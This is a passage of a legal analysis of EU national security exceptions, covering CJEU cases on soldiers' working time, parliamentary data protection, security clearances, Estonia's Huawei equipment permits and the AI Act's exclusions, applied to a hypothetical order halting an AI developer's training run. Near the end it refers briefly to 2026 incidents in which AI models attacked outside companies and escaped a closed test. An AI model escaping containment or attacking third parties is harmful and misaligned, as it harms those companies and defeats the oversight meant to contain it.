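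The practical complaint has some force. On Monday the directive would cover a sergeant who services helicopters at her base. It would stop covering her when her regiment leaves on exercise on Tuesday and cover her again when she returns, so the army would need two kinds of rota. The Court replied that rest periods in ordinary service do not prevent the army from sending a soldier on an operation at short notice (paragraph 72). It also noted that the directive lets states depart from several of its rules for guard duty and for services that must run continuously. These points answer most of the worry about readiness. They don't answer the wish for a single status for all soldiers, though France would have to show that its defence depends on one, which would be hard to do for a helicopter mechanic's rest days.

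The Conseil d'État was already considering a French case on the question, which a member of the departmental gendarmerie had brought in December 2019. He wanted the 48-hour limit applied to his force, which is military but mostly does police work. According to the Conseil d'État's *European directive on working time*, the ministers conceded that only a "very small" part of that work could fall within the Court's exceptions. The gendarme still lost, on 17 December 2021, because the judges found that the existing rules already respected the limit. They reasoned that working time may be averaged over six months, and that gendarmes' stand-by hours did not have to count because they live in barracks, unlike the soldier in B.K., whose barracks were separate from his home.

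The Conseil d'État was prepared to apply its constitutional safeguard, this time to protect the availability of the armed forces at all times and in all places, but as with the data storage rules, it found that it did not need to. The French government (2021) welcomed the decision. France had lost the argument about scope but did not have to change the gendarmes' hours.

### An undercover officer's name

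The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde v WK* (2024) arose from an Austrian parliamentary inquiry. In April 2018 the lower house set up a committee to find out whether politicians had influenced the BVT, the federal office that protected the constitution and fought terrorism. One witness, WK, asked the committee to keep him anonymous, but parliament published the minutes online with his full name. WK, who said he was working undercover in a police group that fought street crime, complained to the data protection authority. The authority refused to act, reasoning that as part of the executive it could not supervise the legislature.

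The GDPR does not apply to activities outside the scope of EU law, and its preamble gives "activities concerning national security" as an example. This wording favours governments, since the EU's legislature wrote it and an inquiry into a counterterrorism office surely concerns national security. But the Court had already read the exclusion narrowly in 2021, in a Latvian case about drivers' penalty points, as covering only data processing by state authorities in an activity intended to safeguard national security or an activity in the same category.

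A parliamentary inquiry into a national security matter does not necessarily safeguard national security. The Austrian committee was checking whether the executive had behaved properly, as parliaments also do in areas such as health and transport. According to the Court's press release, *A parliamentary committee of inquiry must in principle comply with the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024), the regulation in principle applies unless the committee in fact carries out an activity intended to safeguard national security. A note by the law firm Gonzi adds that an activity is not exempt merely because it is characteristic of the state. Because Austria had only one data protection authority, that authority was in principle competent to deal with WK's complaint, even though it concerned a parliamentary committee.

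The strict reading took little power away from Austria. Article 23 of the GDPR lets states restrict people's data rights by legislation to protect national security, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate, so a parliament with a real security reason can still rely on it. The broad reading would also have removed an undercover officer's protection on security grounds, which would have been an odd result.

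### One company, two clearances

In September 2018, Slovakia's National Security Authority gave Protectus, a Slovak company formerly called BONUL, a clearance to see Slovak secrets. Two months later it issued a certificate that let the company handle EU documents classified as secret. The authority then received information that the company or members of its board were under criminal investigation, and that the company had paid "unusual sums" to other companies under investigation. The authority also held classified evidence. In August 2020 it revoked the clearance, and this also ended the certificate, which depended on the clearance under Slovak law.

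Protectus challenged both decisions without having seen most of the classified evidence. It could rely on the Charter only if Slovakia had been implementing EU law. In *Protectus* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union found that Slovakia had been doing so for one of the two documents but not the other.

The Court held that Slovakia was not implementing EU law when it withdrew the Slovak clearance, because EU law "at the present stage of its development" contains no general rules on who may see a state's own secrets (paragraph 44). It reached the opposite conclusion on the EU certificate, because a 2013 Council decision requires companies that handle the EU's secrets under contract to hold one, and sets minimum checks. Slovakia, Estonia and France argued that the power to withdraw the certificate had stayed with the states. The Court replied that a state that uses discretion given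 by EU legislation is still implementing that legislation. Slovakia also relied on Article 4(2), and the Court answered with the mere-fact rule in paragraph 62. MediaLaws' *5G Infrastructure, National Security and EU Constitutionalism* notes that the Advocate General in the Estonian Huawei case later quoted that rule.

Protectus also confirms that a company has the right, which the Court recognised in ZZ, to learn at least the essence of the grounds against it. Letting its lawyer see the secret file is not enough if the authority can refuse that access without consequences and the lawyer may not tell the client what the file contains. But an authority with several grounds may rely on only some of them and disclose the essence of just those.

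The company lost the certificate only because it lost the clearance, so it must also learn why it lost the clearance (paragraph 80). At least in a dispute about the certificate, Slovakia therefore has to explain a decision to which the Charter does not apply.

### What the exempt activities have in common

These cases exempt from EU law specific activities that the state itself carries out for security, such as a military operation or a decision about access to its own secrets. They do not exempt whole subject areas or types of body. B.K. fits this well, since the same army is exempt when it fights but bound when it repairs trucks. The exemption for disasters fits less well, because rescuing people from a flood is not usually a national security matter, but that exemption comes mainly from the wording of the directive, not from Article 4(2). In the Austrian case, neither the subject (a counterterrorism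 office) nor the body (a parliament) was enough for an exemption.

Protectus is harder to fit. The same authority took both decisions on the same day, for the same reason and on the same evidence, but the Charter applied to only one of them. So the Charter can apply even when the state itself acts for a security purpose. If EU legislation governs the activity, as it governs the certificate, the state has to follow it.

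The principle of conferral already leaves the states any power the EU has not been given, so it is again unclear what the national security clause adds. In the case on Slovak secrets it seems to have added nothing, because the Court relied only on the lack of EU rules. Article 4(2) did more in B.K., where the Court used it to keep military operations and training out of a directive worded to cover every sector. The Court has not had to say whether the clause would stop the EU from passing general rules on national secrets.

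For a government worried about an AI developer, the Slovak clearance is the most practical example. If the developer works on classified national projects, the government can withdraw its clearance without satisfying the Charter. Protectus did not raise the free movement rules, which a company from another member state might still invoke. But the developer would lose only its secret contracts and could keep training models for everyone else. Stopping that training would mean regulating the company's own business, which none of the exempt activities in these cases involves.

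## Elisa Eesti: an order to stop using Huawei equipment

The Estonian dispute over Huawei equipment, Elisa Eesti (C-354/24), is the closest precedent for a halting order. A government restricted the technology of a private company with ordinary civilian customers on national security grounds. The Court of Justice had not ruled by early December 2026, although Mondaq had expected a judgment before the end of the year. The fullest reasoning so far is in Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta's Opinion of 19 March 2026, which does not bind the Court or the Estonian court that referred the case.

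The judges may well depart from Ćapeta's opinion. She was also the Advocate General in Xella, the case about the Hungarian quarry, where the judges were stricter with the government than she had proposed.

### Permits with an end date

Elisa Eesti belongs to the Finnish company Elisa Oyj and is one of Estonia's three nationwide mobile operators, according to Just Security's *Cybersecurity Meets Geopolitics at Top EU Court*. A mobile network consists mainly of a core, which controls the network and carries its combined traffic, and a radio network, made up of the base stations that phones connect to. Elisa bought its core from the European manufacturers Ericsson and Nokia, and its radio network from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. The dispute concerns only the radio network.

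Estonia's Electronic Communications Act requires operators to get a permit for the hardware and software in their networks, which must not endanger national security. The authorities use 12 criteria to decide whether a manufacturer is high-risk. They include whether the manufacturer's home country disregards democracy and human rights, behaves aggressively in cyberspace, has carried out cyberattacks on EU states, or controls the manufacturer without independent courts to check it. According to Just Security, Huawei meets all four.

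In 2022 Elisa applied for permits from the TTJA, Estonia's consumer protection and technical supervision office. The TTJA consulted the Cybersecurity Council of the government's Security Committee, and the authorities classified Huawei's equipment as high-risk. They granted the permits, but with end dates. Covington's *CJEU Advocate General indicates that communications network operators can lawfully be required* (2026) gives these as 31 December 2025 for equipment in the 5G network and 31 December 2029 for the 2G to 4G networks. The main reason was that Huawei had made all the components, whatever their technical features.

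Elisa went to court on 1 December 2022, according to COBALT's *Considerations for the restriction of technology on national security*. Elisa argued that the authorities had not shown that a risk existed, how likely it was to materialise or how much damage it could do. The 5G permit ran out 11 weeks before Ćapeta delivered her Opinion, so any victory for Elisa would come after its deadline to stop using that equipment.

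### The questions from Tallinn

The Tallinn Administrative Court referred the case in May 2024. Its six questions, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-354/24, Elisa Eesti* (2024), are in simplified form:

1. Does the European Electronic Communications Code, the EU's 2018 directive on telecoms, cover a law that requires permits for network equipment in order to ensure national security?
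2. If so, do the national security clause and a provision of the code still make such a law a purely national matter?
3. If not, does the permit requirement restrict the freedom to provide networks and services?
4. If it does, must a court disregard the law because Estonia did not notify the Commission in advance?
5. If the code does not apply, do the Treaty's rules on goods and the principle of proportionality allow a state to reject high-risk equipment without examining the particular equipment and its use?
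6. Does a permit that is shorter than the useful life of equipment the operator already owned and used amount to a deprivation of property?

The fifth question matters most for companies outside telecoms. The Tallinn judges assumed that the free movement of goods would still protect Elisa even if the national security clause removed the permit law from the code's scope. Ćapeta found that the code applied, so she rephrased the question to ask what the code requires. Her Opinion therefore doesn't show how she would treat a security measure that no EU legislation covers, and the Court may not have to decide that question either.

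### Why the code applies

Ćapeta first concluded that the code covers a law about which equipment an operator may install. Article 40 requires states to ensure that operators take appropriate and proportionate measures to manage risks to the security of their networks and services, and this security includes hardware and software (paragraphs 36 to 41).

Estonia could counter this with the national security clause and Article 1(3)(c) of the code, under which the code does not affect what states do for public order, public security and defence. In paragraph 55 Ćapeta answered with the mere-fact rule, which she took from the Slovak case about Protectus's security clearance. According to COBALT, she also relied on the rulings about phone records and explained that the same principles apply to restrictions on technology.

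Scholars disagree about whether the 2020 rulings interpreted the national security clause or only one privacy directive. Advocate General Ćapeta read them as interpreting the clause, since she applied them to Elisa's case, which involves a different directive and no order to store or hand over personal data. Her Opinion is the first to apply the rulings to a company's equipment, but it is only one Advocate General's view. If the judges adopt it, governments could no longer easily argue that the rulings concern only personal data.

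The text of the code supports her too. Under Article 12, states may prevent a company from providing a network only if this is necessary for one of the reasons in Article 52(1) of the TFEU, which include public security. If Article 1(3)(c) removed every security measure from the code's scope, Article 12 would not need to allow for security. The Court used the same kind of argument in La Quadrature du Net to reconcile two provisions of the ePrivacy Directive.

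The precedent is weak support for an AI developer because the code itself sets security requirements. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-354/24* (2026) reports Ćapeta's view that EU and national security interests converge in this field for that reason. Estonia was pursuing an aim that EU legislation had told it to pursue, so it could hardly claim that the subject was not the EU's concern. A state that halted a company in a sector without such legislation could make that claim more easily.

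### Condition or restriction

The code guarantees the freedom to provide networks "subject to the conditions" that it sets. If Estonia's permit law was one of those conditions, it was part of the freedom as the code defines it, and courts would review it less closely. Otherwise it was a restriction, which Estonia had to justify.

Ćapeta classed the order as a restriction rather than a condition (paragraphs 76 to 81). She accepted that security is itself a condition of running a network, because the code makes it one. But each state chooses how to ensure security, and the means it chooses can restrict the freedom to provide networks. According to Covington, she feared that treating security rules as conditions would make it much easier for states to restrict operators and so undermine the single telecoms market the code is meant to create. She added that EU law usually treats a requirement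 for prior approval as a restriction on the free movement of goods, services and capital.

It is reasonable to ask Estonia to justify its system to a judge, although the other view has some merit because Estonia was carrying out the code's order to make its networks secure. A state can comply with Article 40 in many ways, such as testing equipment, requiring a second supplier or limiting who may install software updates, and Estonia chose a system under which an operator may use nothing without permission. An order to stop a training run would be a restriction on any view, because it doesn't set terms on which the developer can continue.

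### General suspicion and specific risk

Ćapeta found a restriction and then considered whether it was justified. She accepted that the security of telecoms networks is part of public security, which the Court had already recognised in Radiosistemi, a case Just Security cites. In paragraph 104 she explained that disrupting a country's networks can harm other sectors of the economy and daily life, and that people need secure networks to exercise rights such as freedom of expression.

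Estonia therefore has an accepted aim, and because that aim counts as public security, Estonia may not need to show a threat to the basic structures of the state. It still has to show a genuine, present and sufficiently serious risk, and the restriction must be proportionate. A precaution against a supplier that has not yet done anything can still address a "present" risk, because a risk can exist years before any harm. If Huawei could switch off Estonian base stations on orders from Beijing, for example, the risk already exists.

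The hardest question is how specific the authorities have to be. The Tallinn court had asked whether problems with the manufacturer's home state carry over to the manufacturer, and whether the manufacturer's risks carry over to the particular hardware and software. It had also asked what the equipment does, where it sits in the network and how important it is there.

These are steps in one argument, and any of them can fail. China may be able to give its companies secret orders, but the authorities must ask whether it could give them to Huawei and, if so, whether Huawei could carry them out through this equipment. Huawei might be able to do so through a base station that receives its software updates, but not through a steel mast it made, because the mast runs no software.

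In paragraph 110, Ćapeta says that the authorities must make a specific assessment of the risks the equipment poses. She says the analysis "may involve, for example" the type of equipment, the manufacturer, or the state where the manufacturer is based. Summaries of the Opinion differ in emphasis. Mondaq presents the assessment as a rigorous test that requires a clear link between the risks and the manufacturer's home state. The Court's press release begins by stating that a state may exclude equipment because its manufacturer poses a risk. It adds that the authorities may assess a non-EU manufacturer differently from an EU one, as long as they do not act on a general suspicion.

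According to Courthouse News, Elisa says that Estonia never did the specific part, and that it made its claims about state influence, vulnerabilities and disruption without analysing the equipment in detail. The complaint looks strong, because the four criteria described above mostly concern the manufacturer's country and the decision relied mainly on the manufacturer's name. But Ćapeta left the point to the Tallinn court and, as Covington notes, broadly approved of the level of detail that Estonian law requires.

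That is less inconsistent than it looks, because a manufacturer that updates its equipment remotely can change what the equipment does after an inspector has approved it. The authorities would then learn little from looking inside each box, and the main technical question becomes whether they can trust the manufacturer. If they explain this for base stations in their decision, they have assessed a specific risk, even though they reach the same conclusion for every Huawei base station. A decision that also covered parts Huawei cannot access after delivery would be harder to defend.

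A government halting an AI developer would also have to show that the dangers of advanced AI apply to this developer's models, and to the training run it wants to stop. A list of high-risk companies would not be enough, nor would the fact that the developer's parent company is American or Chinese. Evidence about an earlier model from the same developer would help, as evidence about Huawei helps Estonia, but the government would need to explain why it expects the new model to behave similarly.

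### What a judge can check

In paragraph 114 Ćapeta said that judging the risk of a manufacturer or its equipment takes "deep knowledge of the technical, political and security aspects", and that the EU courts cannot make that assessment themselves. National courts reviewing a ban should check whether the authorities have given reasonable explanations for finding a genuine risk. They can use special techniques to examine sensitive evidence.

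Under this fairly modest form of review, the judge decides only whether the state has given coherent reasons that support its decision, not whether Huawei is dangerous. This review suits an AI case, since the judge would understand the model even less well than a base station. It also helps governments, because an authority with competent experts can nearly always produce a plausible explanation. The company would still be entitled to the minimum disclosure the Court required in ZZ.

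A Just Security article lists open questions, including how much intelligence the authorities must disclose or summarise, and how a court can judge proportionality without seeing all the evidence. The article predicts that more operators will sue if the Court follows the Opinion. It traces the demand for specific reasons to Kadi (2008), in which the Court annulled an EU measure that froze the assets of a Saudi businessman who had not been told the evidence against him.

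A further difficulty arises when one body assesses the risk and another signs the decision. In Estonia the TTJA issued the permits and the Cybersecurity Council advised it on security, and the Lithuanian procurement cases involve a similar arrangement. Maculevičienė, in *The Balance Between National Security and EU Public Procurement Law*, warns of an "accountability gap" if each body leaves it to the other to answer the company. According to Mondaq's *CJEU Advocate General Outlines Strict Safeguards For National Security Exclusions*, Advocate General Biondi would let a security body give opinions that bind the contracting authority, but only if the security body itself respects the basic requirements of EU law. Elisa avoided the gap by suing both bodies. An AI developer would be wise to do the same if a minister halted its work on the advice of an intelligence service.

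### Relying on EU risk assessments

Estonia could draw on EU-level documents as well as its own intelligence. It cited a 2019 Commission recommendation on the security of 5G networks, the risk assessments that the member states coordinated afterwards, the 5G toolbox (a set of recommended measures from a group that brings national authorities together), and a Commission communication on how states had put the toolbox into practice. None of these documents is binding, but Ćapeta considered them relevant (paragraphs 116 and 117) because they reflect a joint assessment that suppliers such as Huawei pose materially higher risks, as MediaLaws explains.

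This makes sense as evidence. A judge in Tallinn who cannot evaluate secret reports can see that other governments and the Commission reached the same view, which makes it less likely that Estonia was favouring a local supplier or repeating a rumour. But the communication dates from June 2023, after the decision that Elisa challenged in December 2022, so it can show that Estonia's conclusion was reasonable but not what the authorities considered when they reached it. The joint documents also describe a supplier in general, and somebody still has to connect them to the equipment in Elisa's network.

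The member states also disagreed on what to do about the risk. Just Security reports that only 10 or 11 of them had taken concrete legal steps against high-risk suppliers, and that Germany decided in 2024 to remove Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese manufacturer, from the core of its 5G networks by the end of 2026. Elisa has no Huawei equipment in its core, so it can fairly ask why Estonia needs the equipment removed from the radio network as well. The comparison with Germany isn't decisive, because the Court has long accepted that one state may protect itself more strictly than another, but Estonia still needs an answer that goes beyond the toolbox.

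The Commission wants to settle such differences with legislation. Its proposed revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act would let it require operators across the Union to remove components from countries it designates as high-risk. If that became law, a state enforcing such a ban would be carrying out EU legislation, so EU law would clearly apply.

### If Estonia never told the Commission

Article 12 of the code requires a state to notify the Commission when it restricts the freedom to provide networks. Elisa argued that the permit law was inapplicable because Estonia had not done so. It was unclear from the facts whether Estonia had notified the Commission, but Ćapeta thought this did not matter for Elisa's case (paragraph 93).

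She compared the code with another EU directive, known as TRIS, on technical rules for products and online services. Under TRIS, a state must send the Commission a draft and normally wait three months before adopting it, so that the Commission and other states can object. Since 1996 the Court has held that national courts must disregard technical rules that a state failed to notify. The code has no waiting period and does not make the national law depend on the Commission's approval. A state that fails to notify breaks its duty to the Commission, which can sue, but the law still applies to operators.

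Whether a failure to notify defeats a national measure could therefore depend on which legislation required the notification. An order addressed to a single developer would not be a technical rule, because technical rules are general, but a new law that specifically regulated online AI services might be one. TRIS has an urgent procedure for, among other things, serious and unforeseeable threats to public safety. Using it would remove an easy ground for challenging the law.

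### Who pays for the replacement

Elisa's last argument was about compensation. Article 17(1) of the Charter has three sentences on property. The first protects the right to own and use lawfully acquired possessions. The second allows the state to deprive somebody of them only in the public interest, under conditions laid down by law, and with fair compensation paid in good time. The third lets the law regulate the use of property as far as the general interest requires, and does not mention compensation.

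Whether an operator is compensated can therefore depend on which sentence applies. Suppose an operator pays 10 million euros for antennas that should last ten years, and its permit expires after six. On a simple calculation, it loses 4 million euros' worth of use. The state must pay fair compensation if it has deprived the operator of property, but may owe nothing if it has only regulated how the property is used.

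Ćapeta applied the third sentence. In paragraph 129 she found that the permits did not affect the essence of Elisa's property rights, which Covington attributes to Elisa being able to keep using the equipment until the end dates. Elisa also still owns the antennas after those dates and can, in principle, sell them to an operator in a country that allows them.

The objection is that a base station is worth very little to an Estonian operator that may not use it in Estonia, and that a later end date only postpones the loss. Ćapeta partly accepted this. She would have the national court consider reasonable compensation in two situations, both of which depend on how heavy the burden is.

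- The operator did not have enough time to adapt (paragraphs 133 to 135). The court should count from the day when somebody first proposed the amendments to the Electronic Communications Act until the final deadline, and not just from the day of the permit decision.
- The burden was out of proportion to the aim (paragraphs 136 and 137). The court should weigh the interest in secure networks, and the market risks that a prudent operator could have anticipated.

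The way of counting time favours the state, because the operator has a longer warning when parliament is slow. Counting only from its application, Elisa had seven years for its 2G to 4G equipment. The reference to a prudent operator also favours the state, at least for equipment Elisa bought after governments began to worry publicly about Huawei. Elisa's case is strongest for equipment it bought before then.

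A lawful halting order would probably be even less like a deprivation of property than the permits were, because the developer keeps its computers and can use them again after 90 days. Unlike Elisa, though, the developer would get no time to adapt. If it had rented 100 million euros' worth of computing power for that period, it could argue that it bore the whole loss overnight. The state would reply that a company training a kind of model that has already attacked other companies should have expected such an order. A court might well award compensation for part of the loss, and the government could strengthen its case for keeping the order by offering compensation from the start, since that would lighten the developer's burden.

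### Denmark pays TDC NET

Three months after the Opinion, a Danish court decided a similar dispute in the telecoms company's favour. Xu (2026), in *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear*, reports that TDC NET, Denmark's largest operator of digital infrastructure, had used Huawei equipment since 2011 in a network that carries many signals on different wavelengths through one optical fibre. It signed a new agreement with Huawei in 2020. A telecoms security law took effect in 2021, and in 2023 the Danish Centre for Cybersecurity ordered TDC NET to remove the equipment.

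TDC NET accepted that it had to replace the equipment but wanted the state to pay. According to doi.dk's *TDC wants compensation for replacing equipment* (2026), the Eastern High Court in Copenhagen had to decide whether the order amounted to expropriation. On 24 June 2026 the court held that it did, and awarded TDC NET 80 million kroner (about 12 million US dollars) of the 195 million it had claimed. The court gave weight to the fact that TDC NET had built its network in good faith, that the ban in practice forced it to replace the whole network, and that the order was aimed specifically at the company and "went beyond ordinary regulation".

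The Danish court applied the Danish Constitution, which guarantees full compensation for expropriation, rather than Article 17 of the Charter. The two results are compatible because, under Article 53, the Charter does not reduce the protection that national constitutions give in their own field. An operator in Denmark can get compensation for an order that, on Ćapeta's view, would bring it none in Estonia unless Estonian law is more generous than the Charter.

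The Danish reasoning would apply fairly well to an AI developer, because a halting order names one company and goes beyond ordinary regulation. But TDC NET lost its network permanently, and judges may find it harder to call a 90-day halt expropriation.

Denmark, one of seven states besides Estonia that filed written observations in Elisa Eesti, had reason to worry about the outcome. The bill behind its law, as introduced in the Danish parliament, let the Centre for Cybersecurity impose a ban only if milder measures could not protect the state's security effectively. It also provided for full compensation when a ban amounted to expropriation. Those rules are easily compatible with the Opinion. But the bill also excluded the chapters of Denmark's Public Administration Act that give a company the right to see its file, to comment before the decision and to receive reasons, and it ruled out any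 appeal to another administrative authority.

If the Court holds that the code covers equipment bans, Danish bans fall under EU law too. Denmark would then have to give reasonable explanations for a ban, and the company would have to be told the essence of the grounds in court. If reasons were missing, a Danish judge could probably demand them during the lawsuit. The Danish procedure would still look weak compared with what Ćapeta asks of Estonia, and a government drafting a law on halting orders should not copy that part.

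### Romania waits

In Romania, Huawei itself is suing. A 2021 law allows operators to use 5G equipment only from manufacturers the government has authorised, and the government must follow the opinion of the Supreme Council of National Defence. In February 2024 the council rejected Huawei's application, and the prime minister signed the refusal eight days later. Moise (2026), in *Procesul Huawei împotriva statului român a fost suspendat*, reports that four Huawei companies went to court that April. They argued that the refusal did not rest on an objective assessment or on any concrete finding about Huawei's conduct.

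On 1 July 2026 the Bucharest Court of Appeal suspended the case until the Court of Justice decides Elisa Eesti. It had already sent Huawei's objections to the 2021 law to Romania's Constitutional Court in April. The judges are evidently waiting because they think EU law may decide the dispute.

Romania's refusal looks more vulnerable than Estonia's permits. Romania turned down a manufacturer for all 5G networks, whereas Estonia dealt with particular equipment in one operator's network and let it stay for some years. Romania said that its security bodies had assessed the risks, threats and vulnerabilities, and it also invoked its obligations to the EU, NATO and its strategic partners. Under the Opinion, an obligation to an ally does not replace an assessment of what the equipment could do, though it may well explain a refusal politically. The refusal also has large consequences, because about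 79% of Romania's 5G infrastructure used Chinese technology in 2023, the second-highest dependence in the EU according to a study that Moise cites. Another study put the cost of excluding Huawei at about 2.7 billion euros, but Huawei commissioned it, so the figure deserves caution.

A developer under a halting order would resemble Huawei in this case more than Elisa, because the state would be objecting to the developer's own product, not to something it had bought. Like both companies, it would also face a long wait for a final answer. Huawei has been waiting since April 2024 and Elisa since December 2022.

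## The AI Act's own exclusion for national security

In Elisa Eesti, Advocate General Ćapeta relied on a telecoms code that sets security requirements. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer is the AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689. But the AI Act has a national security exclusion, and the member states pressed for its wording after they lost the 2020 cases on phone data.

### What Article 2(3) excludes

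The exclusion has three parts, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces as they stand after the July 2026 amendments. First, the Act does not apply to areas outside EU law and does not "affect the competences of the Member States concerning national security", whatever type of entity a state has entrusted with the work. Second, it does not apply to AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity" involved. Third, it does not apply to systems that are not on the EU market but whose output is used in the EU exclusively for those purposes.

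The preamble confirms that private companies can benefit from the exclusion, which applies to "a public or private entity" according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*. The recital lists Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union as one of the reasons for the exclusion.

Suppose an intelligence service hires a software company to translate intercepted radio messages, using an AI system that the company builds and runs on its own computers. The Act does not apply, even though the company is private. If the company also sells the system to courts for translating witness statements, the Act applies to that product, because its purpose is no longer exclusively national security.

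The test is therefore the purpose of the AI system. Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider (the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) intends, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The developer in the hypothetical case trains general-purpose models for civilian customers, and a minister who halts its work for security reasons does not change what those models are for. A model's ability to break into computer networks does not by itself make it a national security system.

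The second part also mentions only AI systems, while other paragraphs of Article 2 mention "AI systems or AI models". In the Act, a model is the trained component and a system is the product that a company builds around it. Read literally, the second part would not exclude a general-purpose model even if a company trained it only for an army. The drafters may have overlooked this.

The first part is more useful to a government that wants to halt a developer. The government could argue that deciding which training runs endanger the country is a national security competence, which the Act must leave alone. The words about entities do not help much, because they describe an entity the state has entrusted with a task, and a company ordered to stop has no such task. The rest of the sentence has no such limit, so the argument depends on what the competence includes. In 2020 the Court refused to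 accept that it includes a power to give companies orders free of EU law. Even if the argument succeeded, it would remove only the AI Act as an obstacle, because a regulation cannot suspend the Treaty's rules on services or establishment.

### Does the exclusion contradict the Court?

In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou writes that the exclusion "arguably" goes against the Court's case law. She reads paragraphs 102 to 104 of La Quadrature du Net as confining the national security exception to practices that involve no private actor, whereas Article 2(3) exempts private actors too. She regards the Court's case law as part of primary law, the level of EU law to which the Treaties belong, and concludes that it overrides the Act.

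She also sees a problem of timing. The Court separates national security from public security partly by asking whether a threat is specific or permanent. When a company puts a product on the market, it has to decide whether the product is exclusively for national security, but nobody yet knows which kind of threat the customer will use it against.

In 2020 the Court was interpreting a directive whose exclusion did not specify who had to be acting, while the exclusion in the AI Act does. In paragraph 101 the Court accepted that an older directive with different wording might have excluded security work by companies. If a directive could do that, a regulation can too. The EU does not have to legislate on everything within its powers, and passing no AI Act at all would not have breached the Treaty.

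This reply shows a weakness in Vogiatzoglou's argument. The legislature can word its next act differently after the Court interprets a directive, but it is bound by the Court's interpretation of the Treaties. Her argument therefore depends on the Court having interpreted the Treaties' national security clause in its 2020 rulings, and scholars disagree about whether it did.

But even if the rulings are about the clause, they do not clearly forbid the exclusion. They prevent a state from using the clause to escape EU rules that apply to a company, without requiring the EU to write such rules for every company. The EU was entitled to leave the contractor's translation system out of the AI Act, and any other EU law whose terms cover the contractor still applies. Vogiatzoglou likewise argues that the GDPR and the Charter still apply to a security system that uses data internet providers originally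 collected.

The Court could also reduce the conflict by interpreting the exclusion strictly, which the word "exclusively" would make easy. It interpreted the GDPR's exclusion strictly in the case of the Austrian undercover officer.

Vogiatzoglou doubts that the exclusion will change much in practice. Security agencies often lack the money and skills to build AI systems without industry's help. A company that supplies both the police and an intelligence service would need a version for the police that complies with the Act, and a separate version for the intelligence service that need not comply may not be worth the expense. She suspects that the exclusion may serve "more as a power play". She finds a similar exclusion in the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI harder to justify, because the same organisation's European Convention on Human Rights does not exclude national security.

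### Commentary and cases since 2024

Later commentary has focused more on the exclusion's consequences than on its legality. Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2026) criticizes the Act for leaving military and national security AI largely unregulated. Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* argues that governments in the EU and in candidate countries invoke national security to deploy AI without regulatory scrutiny, particularly in surveillance and counterterrorism. It proposes that the Court's case law set the threshold for such claims.

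These critics worry about states using AI against people. With a halting order, the state would instead be stopping someone else from developing AI, which may appeal to some of the same critics. But a government would rely on the same clause in both cases. A court that accepted a vague security claim against an unpopular AI company would find it harder to reject one in a surveillance case.

The Court of Justice has not yet interpreted Article 2(3). *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, May 2026) identified two references, C-806/24 and C-245/25, as the first to invoke the Act's substantive provisions. Both concern Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with AI, and Smith thought neither could succeed on that basis yet.

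The Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the AI Act and has been in force since 27 July. It replaced paragraphs 2 and 7 of Article 2 and added a paragraph 13, but left the national security exclusion unchanged.

### What the Act forbids a state to do

Article 2(3) does not exclude civilian models, so the Act may prohibit a state from stopping a developer. The strongest obstacle to such an order is in recital 1. According to the text published by the Council of the EU (2024), the Act is a uniform framework for developing, selling and using AI systems, and it prevents member states from restricting any of these activities unless it explicitly authorises them to. The EU passed the Act partly because it feared that member states would adopt their own AI rules to reassure worried citizens, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*,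 a commentary.

Recitals explain legislation but are not binding. The Court uses them to interpret a law's articles, but does not let them contradict those articles. If recital 1 were binding, a halting order would be unlawful whatever the threat and however proportionate the order, because no article of the Act authorises a state to stop a training run.

The recital lists development among the activities that states may not restrict, but the articles are narrower. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models before they are placed on the market or put into service, so most development falls outside the Act.

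A developer could try to reconcile the two by arguing that the legislature deliberately left unreleased models alone to support innovation, which Article 1 names as one of the Act's aims, and that a state defeats that choice by regulating them. This is a reasonable account of what the legislature wanted, but the government has the better legal argument, because a regulation that does not apply to an activity can hardly forbid a state to restrict it.

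The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not put unreleased models outside EU law, however. The paragraph requires developers to carry out these activities "in accordance with applicable Union law", so the legislature assumed that other EU rules still applied to them. (Article 2(6) separately excludes systems and models that somebody develops and puts into service for the sole purpose of scientific research. A company training a model for paying customers could not use it.)

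### When development ends

The dividing line is the moment when a company first makes a model available on the EU market. Under Article 3, this means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not customers pay, so offering a model as a free download counts. Training the next model in a closed data centre does not count, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

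Four situations complicate this line.

A company may further train a model it already sells. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, a model's life begins with the large pre-training run, the long first stage in which it learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. Later training by the same provider counts as part of the same model, but a new pre-training run begins a new one. On this view, the Act already covers a model that is on sale while the company improves it, and the government can no longer rely on Article 2(8). The guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation, and the Court may disagree.

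A company may also use an unreleased model for its own work. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union" for its intended purpose. If a developer's engineers write code every day with an assistant built on the unreleased model, the company has probably put the assistant into service, and Article 2(8) no longer covers it. This would have little practical effect, because most of the Act's duties concern high-risk systems. Those duties begin to apply in December 2027 at the earliest, and a coding assistant is unlikely to be high-risk.

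The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. There is only a weak argument that the tests in the 2026 incidents, in which models attacked outside companies, became real-world tests and so brought the models under the Act. The Act uses the term for planned trials and requires a document that sets out the trial's objectives, methods, duration and monitoring. An escape from a closed test is not part of such a plan.

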